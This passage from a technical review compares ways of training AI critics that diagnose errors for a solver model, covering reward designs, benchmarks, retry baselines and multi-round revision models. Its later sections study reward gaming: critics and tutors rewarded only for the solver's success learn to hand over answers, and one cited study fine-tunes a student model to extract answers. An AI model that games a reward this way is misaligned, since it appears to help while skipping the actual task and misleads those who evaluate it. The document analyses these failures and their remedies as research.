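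On MATH, the supervised critic had already added 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained over the first attempt before reinforcement learning, and some of that may come from giving a solver trained to revise a second try. SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to correct itself, is a more demanding comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, SCoRe reached 56.5%, while Critique-RL reached 58.4% with a frozen solver. A separate critic therefore seems worth having, though the advantage is small.

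Final accuracy is 0.4 points lower on MATH and 2.8 points lower on AQuA (seven questions out of 254) with the change reward than with the correctness reward. The two rewards have the same average gradient, so this drop is more likely to be luck than the result of a poorer match between the change reward and the final test, which is how Xi and colleagues explain it. Every other ablation on AQuA lowers final accuracy by between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so those drops are weak evidence about which parts of the method matter.

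The drops on MATH are more informative. Leaving out Stage I lowers the score by only one point, because Stage II also includes the verdict reward. Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from Stage II lowers it by 1.3 points. This removal harms judgment most clearly on AQuA, where verdict accuracy falls from 68.2% at the end of Stage I to 61.6%, close to the supervised critic's starting accuracy. Training for usefulness alone can apparently undo what the critic learned from verdict training.

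Yet the usefulness stage (Stage II) contributed more to final accuracy. On MATH, Stage I raised verdict accuracy by 12 points but final accuracy by 1.7. Stage II raised verdict accuracy by another 4 points and final accuracy by 2.7. When Xi and colleagues ran both stages again, Stage I added 0.9 points of final accuracy and Stage II added 1.5. They didn't try replacing Stage II with further training on verdicts alone, so some of its gain may come from longer training.

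### RefCritic's missing comparison

Tang and colleagues did run that comparison when they built RefCritic. Their reward is

V(c) + λ × U(c)

where U(c) is the share of eight revisions that are right, but only if the first attempt was wrong and the critic correctly said so. Otherwise U(c) is 0. With λ = 1, approving of a right attempt earns 1 and objecting to a wrong one earns between 1 and 2, depending on how often the solver then succeeds. A critique with the wrong verdict earns nothing, even if the solver goes on to find the right answer.

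The critic's verdict matters more in this system than in Critique-RL, because at test time the solver revises only if the critic objects. If the critic approves a correct attempt, the solver leaves it unchanged. The reward has no separate term for keeping correct answers correct, and it doesn't need one.

Training started with λ = 0, which rewards only verdicts, and later switched to λ = 1. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on two years of AIME, a difficult American school competition, and on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems.

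| Critic's training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The score on AIME25 rose from 18.5% to 21.2% with the refinement reward, but continuing to train on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%, so the refinement reward itself contributed 1.6 points. It contributed 1.3 points on AIME24 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench. Reinforcement learning as a whole added 6.2 points on AIME25, 7.8 on AIME24 and 9.1 on OlympiadBench, so the refinement reward accounts for between a sixth and about a quarter of the gain, and the verdict reward for the rest.

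AIME25 has only 30 problems, so 1.6 points is about half a problem. The refinement reward helped on all three benchmarks, so the effect may well be real. But it required thousands of revisions per step, while the comparison run needed none. With the same compute, Tang and colleagues could have trained on verdicts for much longer, and nobody knows how well that critic would have done.

Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts improves revisions a lot, even though supervised training in an earlier pilot raised verdict accuracy with almost no benefit to the solver. One reason is that the critic judges more accurately and so leaves more correct attempts alone. Another may be that it starts to check the work properly. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen-based critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. To judge a competition solution reliably, a critic has to work through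 much of it, and by then it has often found the error it needs to describe.

The refinement reward did less for a stronger model. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, verdict training raised AIME25 accuracy from 51.3% to 55.1%, and the refinement stage raised it to 56.3%. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME24 and from 80.4% to 80.3% on OlympiadBench. Tang and colleagues didn't run the verdict-only comparison for this model, so the 1.2-point gain on AIME25 could come from the extra training rather than the refinement reward. Perhaps a solver this capable mainly needs to be told that its answer is wrong, and can find the error itself.

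RefCritic's results therefore suggest that most of the improvement comes from the verdict reward, and that the usefulness reward adds a little more but takes substantial compute. This fits the arithmetic above, where perfect verdicts earned little extra under the usefulness rewards.

### The same question on web pages

The order of the rewards mattered more in a newer experiment. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write working web pages, then critique and revise them. A browser tested which requirements each page met. The verdict reward measured how well the critic predicted those results from the code alone. The usefulness reward was the average score of three revisions minus the draft's score. The critiques in each group addressed the same draft, so subtracting its score again did not change the advantages. The staged version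 used only the verdict reward for 15 updates, then added the usefulness reward and kept the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2.

| Critic's reward | WebRise, draft | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, draft | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Usefulness only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1% | 33.2% |
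| Verdict, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2% | 38.9% |

The staged reward produced the best revised pages on both benchmarks, which Meng and colleagues take as support for teaching diagnosis first. But one model played all three roles, so changing the critic's reward also changed how well the model wrote first drafts, and the staged version already led before any critique. The usefulness reward alone produced the largest improvement from draft to revision, 3.7 points on WebRise and 11.9 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 for the staged version. Worse drafts leave more to repair, though, so this result doesn't clearly favor the usefulness reward either.

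They also adapted Critique-RL to web pages, with a frozen solver. It scored 33.8 on WebRise, one point more than the same loop of draft, critique and revision without training. On WebGen-Bench it scored 28.5%, below the untrained loop's 31.1%. The two-stage recipe clearly didn't repeat its mathematics gains on web pages, though the team may have tuned a rival's method less carefully than its own.

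## How can one measure whether a critique helped?

Verdict accuracy and final accuracy often did not rise and fall together in these experiments, so a critic can look strong or weak depending on which measure a study reports. Measuring verdict accuracy takes only the critic and an answer key. To find out whether a critique helped, researchers also have to let a solver use it, check the new answer, and rule out that the solver would have improved without the critique.

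### Did the critic find the error?

A critic that only has to answer "correct" or "incorrect" will often be right by luck, so a stricter test asks it to locate the error. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to math problems, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each solution, and a critic has to name that step or conclude that every step is right. Later errors don't count, because a step that correctly uses a wrong number from an earlier step is hard to call right or wrong. Even with reference solutions, the experts disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

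The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. It differs from the F1 that Xie and colleagues used for CTRL's verdicts. If a critic locates the error in 30% of the flawed solutions and approves 90% of the correct ones, its score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 45%, whereas a plain average would be 60%. A critic that approves every solution scores 0 because it locates no errors.

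In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the benchmark. Tang, Xiang and colleagues report that their Qwen-based RefCritic scored 68.0 without any training on individual steps, compared with 49.7 for the same Qwen model before training. The critic apparently learned to locate errors from rewards for verdicts and revisions.

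The experts' labels also showed a problem with using the final answer as the ground truth. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. A critic that points out one of these steps is correct, but most verdict rewards check only the final answer, so they would treat the objection as a false alarm and give it no credit. The solutions came from 2024 models, and newer models may make fewer such errors, but on hard problems some of the verdicts scored as wrong may still be good criticism.

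### Did the answer get better?

A critic can also reach the right verdict with a useless analysis. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025, a different team from RefCritic's) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to 100 MATH problems and asked graduate students to judge the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but the students rated nearly a third of those critiques as low quality because the analysis missed the true error or objected to a correct step.

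The students also rated most of the critiques with wrong verdicts as high quality, but under their instructions, such a critique was low quality only if its analysis contradicted its verdict. A critique could therefore approve a wrong solution and still pass if it was consistent. This part of the study means very little, but the finding about right verdicts doesn't depend on it.

The RealCritic benchmark scores a critique by the correction that follows it. It has eight sets of questions, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice answers. The model being tested receives a question and another model's solution, critiques the solution step by step, and then writes a corrected solution in the same response. The model's score is the share of its corrected solutions that have the right final answer. About half of the supplied solutions are already right, so a model that changed none of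 them would score about 50%.

No second model reads the critique. The score therefore reflects both how well the model explains an error and how well it solves the problem, so a model could score well by writing a token critique and then solving the problem from scratch. Tang, Li and colleagues wrote their prompt to discourage this, and a manual review of 100 responses found that 98% followed the required procedure. But even when a response follows the procedure, its correct answer may come from the model's skill at solving the problem rather than from the critique. The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets.

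| Model | Answering alone | After critiquing its own answer | After critiquing another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

o1-mini ranks first at correcting other models' solutions, and it is the only model that gained from critiquing its own answers. Tang, Li and colleagues take this as a clear separation between reasoning models and the rest.

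The results support a weaker conclusion, because four of the six models scored higher when they answered the questions directly than when they corrected someone else's solutions to them. These four models' corrections beat the 50% baseline by 5 to 9 points, but their direct answers beat it by more.

o1-mini's gain from self-critique is also doubtful. It comes from two sets, ARC (science questions) and College Math, on which o1-mini's first answers were oddly poor. It got 20.1% on College Math, where every other model got at least 40%. Perhaps its first answers were in a format that the checker couldn't read. On the other six sets, self-critique lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.9 points.

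### Better verdicts, same answers

Tang, Xiang and colleagues found the gap between the two kinds of measure in a pilot study, before they designed RefCritic's rewards. They fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model, then tested them as critics on AIME25.

| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critic | – | 14.4% |
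| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no critic | – | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, supervised | 78.9% | 51.4% |

Supervised training raised the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy by almost 29 points but the solver's final accuracy by only half a point. Tang, Xiang and colleagues read the critiques and found that in many, the critic reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning. In others, it located the error but gave vague advice or just restated the problem.

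The critic may have raised its verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% largely by learning to object more often, which would explain part of the gap. The Qwen solver was right only 14.4% of the time, so if the test used a typical sample of its answers, a critic that objected to every one would score about 85.6%. The second model is better evidence because about half of its attempts were right, so constant objection would score only about 51%. Its verdict accuracy rose by 7.4 points, but the revisions got no better.

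A good critique helps only if the solver uses it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. In the pipeline design, a reviewer sends its remarks to a separate solver. In the discussion design, three copies discuss a shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

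| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that point to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changes | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after critiques | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its solver usually kept the old answer. Choosing between the two designs by the accuracy of their warnings would have meant picking the worse one. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered final accuracy, while putting the critique directly into the solver's working context helped somewhat. The designs differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause, and the study didn't train a critic.

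### Predicting repeated revision

If a study reports how often one round of critique repairs and damages answers, it seems that one should be able to work out what several rounds would do. Xie and colleagues set out a model for this when they introduced CTRL. It is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current state. Here the states are "right" and "wrong". It amounts to applying Zhang's formula for the net change in every round. With both rates on the narrower base (wrong attempts for corrections, right attempts for regressions), and with Aₜ as the accuracy after t rounds:

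Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ × (1 − regression rate) + (1 − Aₜ) × correction rate

These conditional rates also appear, under other names, in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). If they stay constant, accuracy approaches a limit:

limit = correction rate ÷ (correction rate + regression rate)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and show that each round multiplies the distance to it by the same factor, 1 − correction rate − regression rate. The starting accuracy affects the accuracy after each round but not the limit.

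Xie and colleagues used the model only for simulations with made-up rates. Their "strong" critic corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, which gives a limit of 75%. Their "weak" critic corrects 15% and spoils 30%, for a limit of 33%.

CTRL reports its CodeContests rates as shares of all problems, so they need converting before they can go into the same formula. After one round, the correction rate was 4.73% and the regression rate was 0.85%. At the start, 92.12% of the programs were wrong and 7.88% were right, so the conditional rates are 4.73 ÷ 92.12 = 5.1% for corrections and 0.85 ÷ 7.88 = 10.8% for regressions. CTRL's critic kept right programs right about as often as the simulated strong critic did, but it corrected wrong ones only a third as often as the simulated weak critic.

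The prediction for the second round is

11.76 × 0.892 + 88.24 × 0.0513 = 10.49 + 4.53 ≈ 15.0

and repeating the step gives the later rounds.

| Rounds | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (used to set the rates) | 11.76% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 14.18% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 15.15% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 16.24% |

The model's predictions are slightly too high after two rounds and far too high after five. Their limit is about 32%, while the measured scores are leveling off at around half that.

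The correction rate must have fallen after the first round, when it was 5.1%. The score rose by 2.42 points in the second round and 0.97 in the third. If those rounds broke no working programs, the correction rate was 2.7% in the second round and 1.1% in the third. If they kept breaking 10.8% of working programs, it was 4.2% and then 2.9%.

This can happen even if the critic and solver are just as good in every round, because the easy repairs happen first. Suppose 100 programs are wrong. Ten of them have a 40% chance of repair in every round, and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The first round repairs about 4.9% of the programs. Only about six of the easy ones are then left, so the second round repairs about 3.5% of the remaining programs, and the third repairs about 2.5%.

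CTRL's loop also stops when the critic judges a program correct. That protects working programs, but if the critic approves a broken one, no later round can repair it.

The constant-rate model has done better elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report a close fit over five rounds for eight models from 2023 and 2024 on eight datasets. They asked each question again without giving the models a critique. Many of their questions were much easier than competition programming, so perhaps fewer were nearly impossible for the models. But *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy mostly stayed flat after the first round of self-correction, and in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) the outcome depended on the kind of error. GPT-3.5, whose mistakes were mostly slips in calculation, kept improving for three rounds. A DeepSeek model, which made fewer such slips and more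 errors in setup and logic, stopped improving after one. Measuring each round is therefore safer than extrapolating from the first.

### A second attempt helps even without feedback

All these before-and-after comparisons share a weakness because they give the solver another try. Suppose a solver has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a checker stops it at the first success. Within ten independent attempts, it will succeed 89% of the time without any feedback. Without the checker, starting over would leave its accuracy at 20%, because it would lose right answers as often as it gained them. A critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well can act as a rough checker, so accuracy may rise even if the solver learns nothing from the advice.

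*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from retrying. The study tested thirteen open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters on olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). Each model acted as both the solver and the "teacher" that wrote the critiques. A solver had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a checker ended the session at the first right answer.

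In the plain-retry condition, the solver received only a request to revise and correct its solution. In the self-feedback condition, it also received a critique from another copy of itself. The last column uses whichever of the thirteen teachers worked best for each solver. The figures are average gains from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

| Task | Plain retries | Self-feedback | Best teacher |
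|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, plain retries produced more than four-fifths of the gain measured with self-feedback, and more than half of the gain with the best teacher. Even plain retries include some feedback, though. The checker stops the session after a right answer, so a request for another attempt tells the solver that its last one was wrong. The other columns show that adding a written diagnosis to this verdict helps a good deal if the teacher is good, but not much if the solver is its own teacher.

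The averages hide large differences between solvers. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B reached 34.4% with plain retries and 62.9% with its own feedback. Six of the thirteen models scored lower with self-feedback than with plain retries, including GPT-OSS-120B, which reached 61.5% with self-feedback and 67.8% with retries. With feedback from its best teacher, GPT-OSS-120B reached 69.7%, about two points higher than with retries.

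Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results inflates the last column somewhat. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap on Omni-MATH, because Gemma4-26B was the best teacher there for ten of the thirteen solvers. The ARC-AGI-1 row is less trustworthy, because its retry and self-feedback runs must have differed in something besides the feedback. On its first attempt, before any feedback, Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles in the retry condition and 53.3% in the self-feedback condition.

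Critiques also take compute that the solver could use for more attempts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that a single gpt-oss-120b agent improved from 56.8% to 78.8% when it could retry after failed submissions. Their discussion design reached 89.2% but generated almost thirteen times as many tokens as the single agent.

RefCritic's results also allow a comparison with majority voting, which needs no trained critic. The solver answers several times, and the most common answer is chosen. On AIME25, the Qwen solver scored 21.2% after one round of critique and revision, and 19.2% with a vote over eight answers. The stronger R1-Distill solver did better with the vote, scoring 61.6% compared with 56.3% for critique and revision. The two methods weren't matched for compute, and generating eight answers may well take more compute than generating one answer, one critique and one revision.

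### Controls for a sound study

To credit a gain to what the critiques contain, a study needs several comparisons. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes three of them in an experiment on writing tasks, with the same drafts, reviser and evaluator throughout: revision with no critique, with a generic critique, and with a critique written for a different example. A full set would be:

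- Equal compute. The solver without a critic gets as many tokens as the solver and critic use together, and spends them on extra attempts, with a vote or a checker to choose among them. If a checker helps one side, it has to help the other side too.
- No critique. The solver sees its first attempt and a request to improve it. This measures the value of a second pass. CTRL's main comparison lacks this condition, though the gain from self-critique was so small that a second pass alone probably wouldn't have added much.
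- A generic critique. Every attempt gets the same text, which mentions no particular error. Akyürek and colleagues did this with "Improve the answer.", and without it their list-sorting critic would have looked more useful than it was.
- A critique from another example. The trained critic's own critiques are shuffled so that each attempt gets one meant for a different attempt. The solver then reads text of the usual length, style and confidence that has nothing to do with its work. If it improves just as much, the critic's diagnoses aren't what helped.
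- Separate counts of corrections and regressions, with the base stated, for every round. A checker that stops at the first success hides regressions completely, so a study that uses one should also run the loop without it.

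## What stops a critic from simply giving the solver the answer?

Rewarding a critic for feedback that helps the solver does not stop it from giving away the answer. A critique that contains the solution gets the same reward as a diagnosis when both lead to a correct revision, and it tends to succeed more often because copying a solution is easier than working out a fix.

Training widens this gap. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a critique's expected advantage is roughly its success rate minus the critic's average. In that invented example the average was 0.57, so the diagnosis, which worked 80% of the time, has an advantage of 0.23, and the replacement program, which always worked, has an advantage of 0.43. Both become more common at first. But once the bare verdict has disappeared and the critic writes the other two equally often, the average is 0.9. The diagnosis then has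 an advantage of −0.1, so training discourages it even though it still works 80% of the time.

A critic can give the solver the answer only if it can solve the task itself. It gains nothing by writing out its own programs if they pass 5% of the time and its diagnoses lead to a repair 20% of the time.

A tutoring experiment suggests how strong the incentive can be. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a frozen Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, in dialogs of up to 16 turns. The student then answered the same problem with the dialog still in view. When the tutor was rewarded only for the student's success, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogs, up from 29.3% before training. The student's solve rate rose by 36.2 points, compared with 11.3 with the untrained tutor, so the tutor had improved greatly by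 the measure used in training.

### Three forms of leakage

**Passing on a supplied answer.** Some experiments show the critic a reference solution so that it can find errors more easily. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave Qwen3-1.7B the reference solution to a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model then had to critique its own wrong solution. It listed five "errors", described each one as correct, and wrote out the reference answer. That critique would earn the full usefulness reward if the solver copied its last line. This is a problem whenever the critic won't have the reference in actual use, because training has taught it to rely on copying.

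A critic that isn't given a reference solution can still solve the task itself and include the answer in its feedback. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw this in *DeepCritic* when they compared their own 7-billion-parameter critic with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. They told the reasoning model to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end and produced the correct answer, so they reported its results separately under the label "answer leakage". The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

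| Critic | Locating errors (average F1) | MATH500, 7B solver | AIME 2024–25, 7B solver | MATH500, 72B solver | AIME 2024–25, 72B solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.0% | 6.7% | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepCritic | 67.1 | 77.2% | 11.7% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (leaks) | 63.4 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 83.4% | 15.0% |

The critic that leaked answers was worse at locating errors, yet the solver did at least as well with it in every column. A reward for usefulness would have favored it. Neither critic had been trained for usefulness, so the leaks came from the reasoning model's existing behavior. Whether the leaks are a fault depends on the purpose, but they certainly are one in a test of whether the critic can diagnose errors.

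A critic can leave the solver almost nothing to do without stating the answer. In a grid puzzle that Cupiał and colleagues print, the solver had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross, but it had reflected two of them instead of rotating them. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, never stated the final grid, but it listed the right rotation for each of the four arms, so the solver only had to carry out the instructions.

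This form is the hardest to judge, because a precise diagnosis of a small bug is nearly the same as the fix. Once the critic points out that sorting keeps duplicates, a competent solver has little left to do in the second-largest function except add `set`. That feedback seems fine, since its detail comes from the error itself. Feedback that drops the solver's approach and describes a different one in full is more doubtful. In tutoring, even giving away the small fix may be a fault, since the student is there to practice finding it.

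### Does it matter if the answer is right?

Someone who just wants a working program could reasonably object to preventing the critic from giving the answer. Human code reviewers often write out the replacement line, and people don't usually consider this leaking the answer. The tests check the program regardless of who wrote the fix, and a critic that withholds a fix it could provide will make the system less effective.

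If only the final result matters, a correct fix is a legitimate critique. But the critic is then a second solver that has seen a draft, and the first solver may be unnecessary. The system can also fix only the problems that the critic can solve. Much of the interest in critics comes from the hope that finding a fault is easier than producing a solution, so that a weaker critic could help a stronger solver. A critic whose training rewarded giving away the answer hasn't learned to help in this way.

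Leakage can also make a critic's skill look more general than it is. Almost any solver can copy a solution, so a critic that writes out solutions may help solvers it wasn't trained with, even if it has learned nothing about explaining errors.

### How often do trained critics leak?

No one appears to have published a leak rate for a critic trained by usefulness in the basic loop of one critique and one revision. The tutor's 89.5% is the nearest figure, but it comes from a dialog, where the tutor has many turns in which to give the answer away.

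Xi and colleagues checked 600 of Critique-RL's critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The verdict was correct in 96.2% of them, and 93.3% were rated high quality. But they didn't count how many gave away the answer, and a critique that contained the full solution might well have been rated high quality. The sample also left out every critique that failed to correct a wrong answer.

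Cupiał and colleagues counted leaks, but their teachers were only prompted, not trained to give useful feedback. They prompted the teachers for the most informative feedback possible "without telling me the final answer". A separate language model, given the reference solution, the student's answer and the teacher's message, labelled the message a leak if it gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial. No more than 5% of messages were leaks when Gemma4-26B was the student on olympiad mathematics and language puzzles. The rate was lowest when the teacher had no access to the answer.

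A 5% leak rate per message is less reassuring over a whole session, because a student with ten attempts can receive nine messages. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of the sessions that used all ten attempts would contain at least one leak. These teachers also had no reward that encouraged leaking.

The evidence for CTRL is only indirect. Revisions guided by its critiques were less similar to the first attempts than revisions guided by self-critique (similarity scores of 0.313 and 0.482). Xie and colleagues parsed each program, gave its variables standard names, and measured how much of the remaining text matched. They think the score was lower because the critic was more willing to recommend structural changes, but a critic that dictated new programs would also lower the score. The supervised stage could also have lowered it without any leak, because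 it taught the critic to recommend starting over whenever a program failed every test.

The size of CTRL's gain doesn't show whether the critic gave away answers either. The base model solved 7.88% of the problems unaided. If a critic with that ability left correct programs alone and rewrote each wrong one itself, it could repair up to about 7.9% of the wrong ones, assuming a failed first attempt didn't make a second less likely to succeed. CTRL repaired fewer, 5.1%, in its first round. A more direct test would measure how much of the revised program already appeared in the critique.

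The line between feedback and the answer can be blurred, as one of CTRL's printed critiques shows. The problem specifies which neighbors in a circle of numbers are equal, and the program must decide whether such a circle exists. The critic correctly objected that the program mishandled the point where the circle closes. It then described a different algorithm in five steps, without writing code. The steps included grouping the positions that must be equal and checking that no "unequal" pair falls within one group.

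### Remedies and what they cost

Withholding the reference answer from the critic prevents it from copying that answer. How much this weakens the feedback depends on how much the critic needs the answer. When Cupiał and colleagues gave Gemma 4 teachers the answers to the language puzzles, the share solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. In competitive programming, where the teachers already had test results, a reference solution made almost no difference. Some of the gain on the puzzles may come from teachers leaking the answers. Maniparambil and colleagues, whose critics all had the reference solution, caution that their test-time gain shows the benefit of critiques written with that access, not that a model can correct itself unaided.

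A critic that can't see the reference can still solve the task itself. Researchers usually add an instruction against giving the answer, such as CTRL's "Do NOT provide direct solutions". This is easy to add, but a usefulness reward doesn't enforce it, and CTRL's five-step algorithm arguably complies with it. Prompts can also fail when another model tries to extract the answer. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), a student model fine-tuned to extract answers got them from a prompted tutor 88% of the time on multiple-choice and programming tasks. A frozen solver doesn't press for answers like this, but the reward still encourages the critic to reveal them.

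More specific instructions to the critic may work better. In *Find, Fix, Reason*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a frozen teacher to help a smaller student model answer questions about videos. They told the teacher to point to a range of frames rather than the exact one. For example, it would ask the student to recount the people in frames 13 to 17 instead of saying that frame 15 shows three people. The student then has to find the evidence itself, and it may fail.

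The more detailed feedback is, the harder it is to avoid revealing the answer. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for feedback on biology questions that would not reveal the answer. Of its 222 messages, 29 still pointed to the answer indirectly. This happened in 24% of messages from the two feedback designs that asked for concrete revision steps or full coverage of the reasoning, and in 7% from the other four. The questions were multiple-choice, and ruling out a few options is often enough to reveal the answer to such questions.

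Filters remove leaks after the critic has written them. Tang, Xiang and colleagues used rules to screen RefCritic's supervised training data for critiques that risked leaking the solution. This discards some training examples, and a rule that catches a stated answer will probably miss an algorithm described in prose. The bigger weakness is that the screening came before reinforcement learning, which rewarded RefCritic for successful revisions without penalizing leaks, so the critic could have started leaking solutions again.

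A length limit makes it harder for the critic to write out a program, but it also leaves less room for explanation. CTRL's limit of 768 tokens is still longer than many short competition programs. In mathematics, a limit does little to keep the critic from giving the answer, which may be a single digit. Maniparambil and colleagues limited critiques to 120 words and required each quotation to come from the student's solution, but GPT-5.2 still ended one comment with "so residue at 0 is 1", which was the answer to the problem.

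Another option is to make leaks expensive during training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had language-model judges read each dialog for leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring, and used the reward

share of the student's answers that are right − λ if any judge rejects the dialog

Under this rule, a leak increases the tutor's reward only if it raises the student's success rate by more than λ times the added chance of rejection. After training, a model other than the training judge counted the tutors' leaks.

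| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Dialogs with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The penalty clearly works, although the uneven middle rows suggest that results vary a good deal by chance between runs. At λ = 1.5, the tutor leaked far less than the untrained model and still helped the student almost twice as much. The drop in the student's gain from 36.2 to 21.2 points overstates the loss in teaching, since much of the lost gain presumably came from copying. But the method needs judges throughout training, and the tutor may learn to write leaks that they don't recognize.

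In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student after the dialog on a variant of the problem with new numbers or a new story. A placeholder hid the tutor's messages during the test, so the student could see only its own turns. Giving the student the answer to the original problem therefore did not raise the reward.

The tutor still handed the student the solution in 61% of dialogs, because nothing penalized it for doing so. Macina and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for any dialog with a factual error or a handover, meaning that the tutor left only trivial work, regardless of what the student had learned. Their method also needed 8,671 pairs of matched problems, and 16 student answers to score each dialog.

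This remedy suits tutors better than critics. A critic's job is to repair a particular attempt, and the same bug may not come up in a variant. If there is just one round, the only text the solver writes after the critique is its revision, so masking would not remove a solution copied into it. Researchers could instead delete the answer from the critique before the solver reads it, but that would miss paraphrases and might remove a number that the explanation needs.

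The last check is to have the critic answer the same problems alone, with the same compute. This is easy to run, though it doesn't prevent leaks. If the critic does as well alone as the pair does together, the solver is adding little. The most informative problems are those the critic fails alone and the solver gets right only after the critique, since the critic is unlikely to have given away a solution it couldn't produce. CTRL's main comparison doesn't include this check. The critic's own programming might have improved during training, because any working program it leaked and the solver copied earned a reward of 1, much as in ordinary reinforcement learning for code.

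## Can usefulness be rewarded when there is no answer key?

Essays, summaries and research reports have no tests to pass, so researchers can reward a critic's usefulness by having another model judge whether the revision is better than the first attempt. But the judge may be wrong, and training then pushes the critic toward feedback that leads to revisions the judge wrongly prefers. As with tests, a better revision also doesn't prove that the critique helped.

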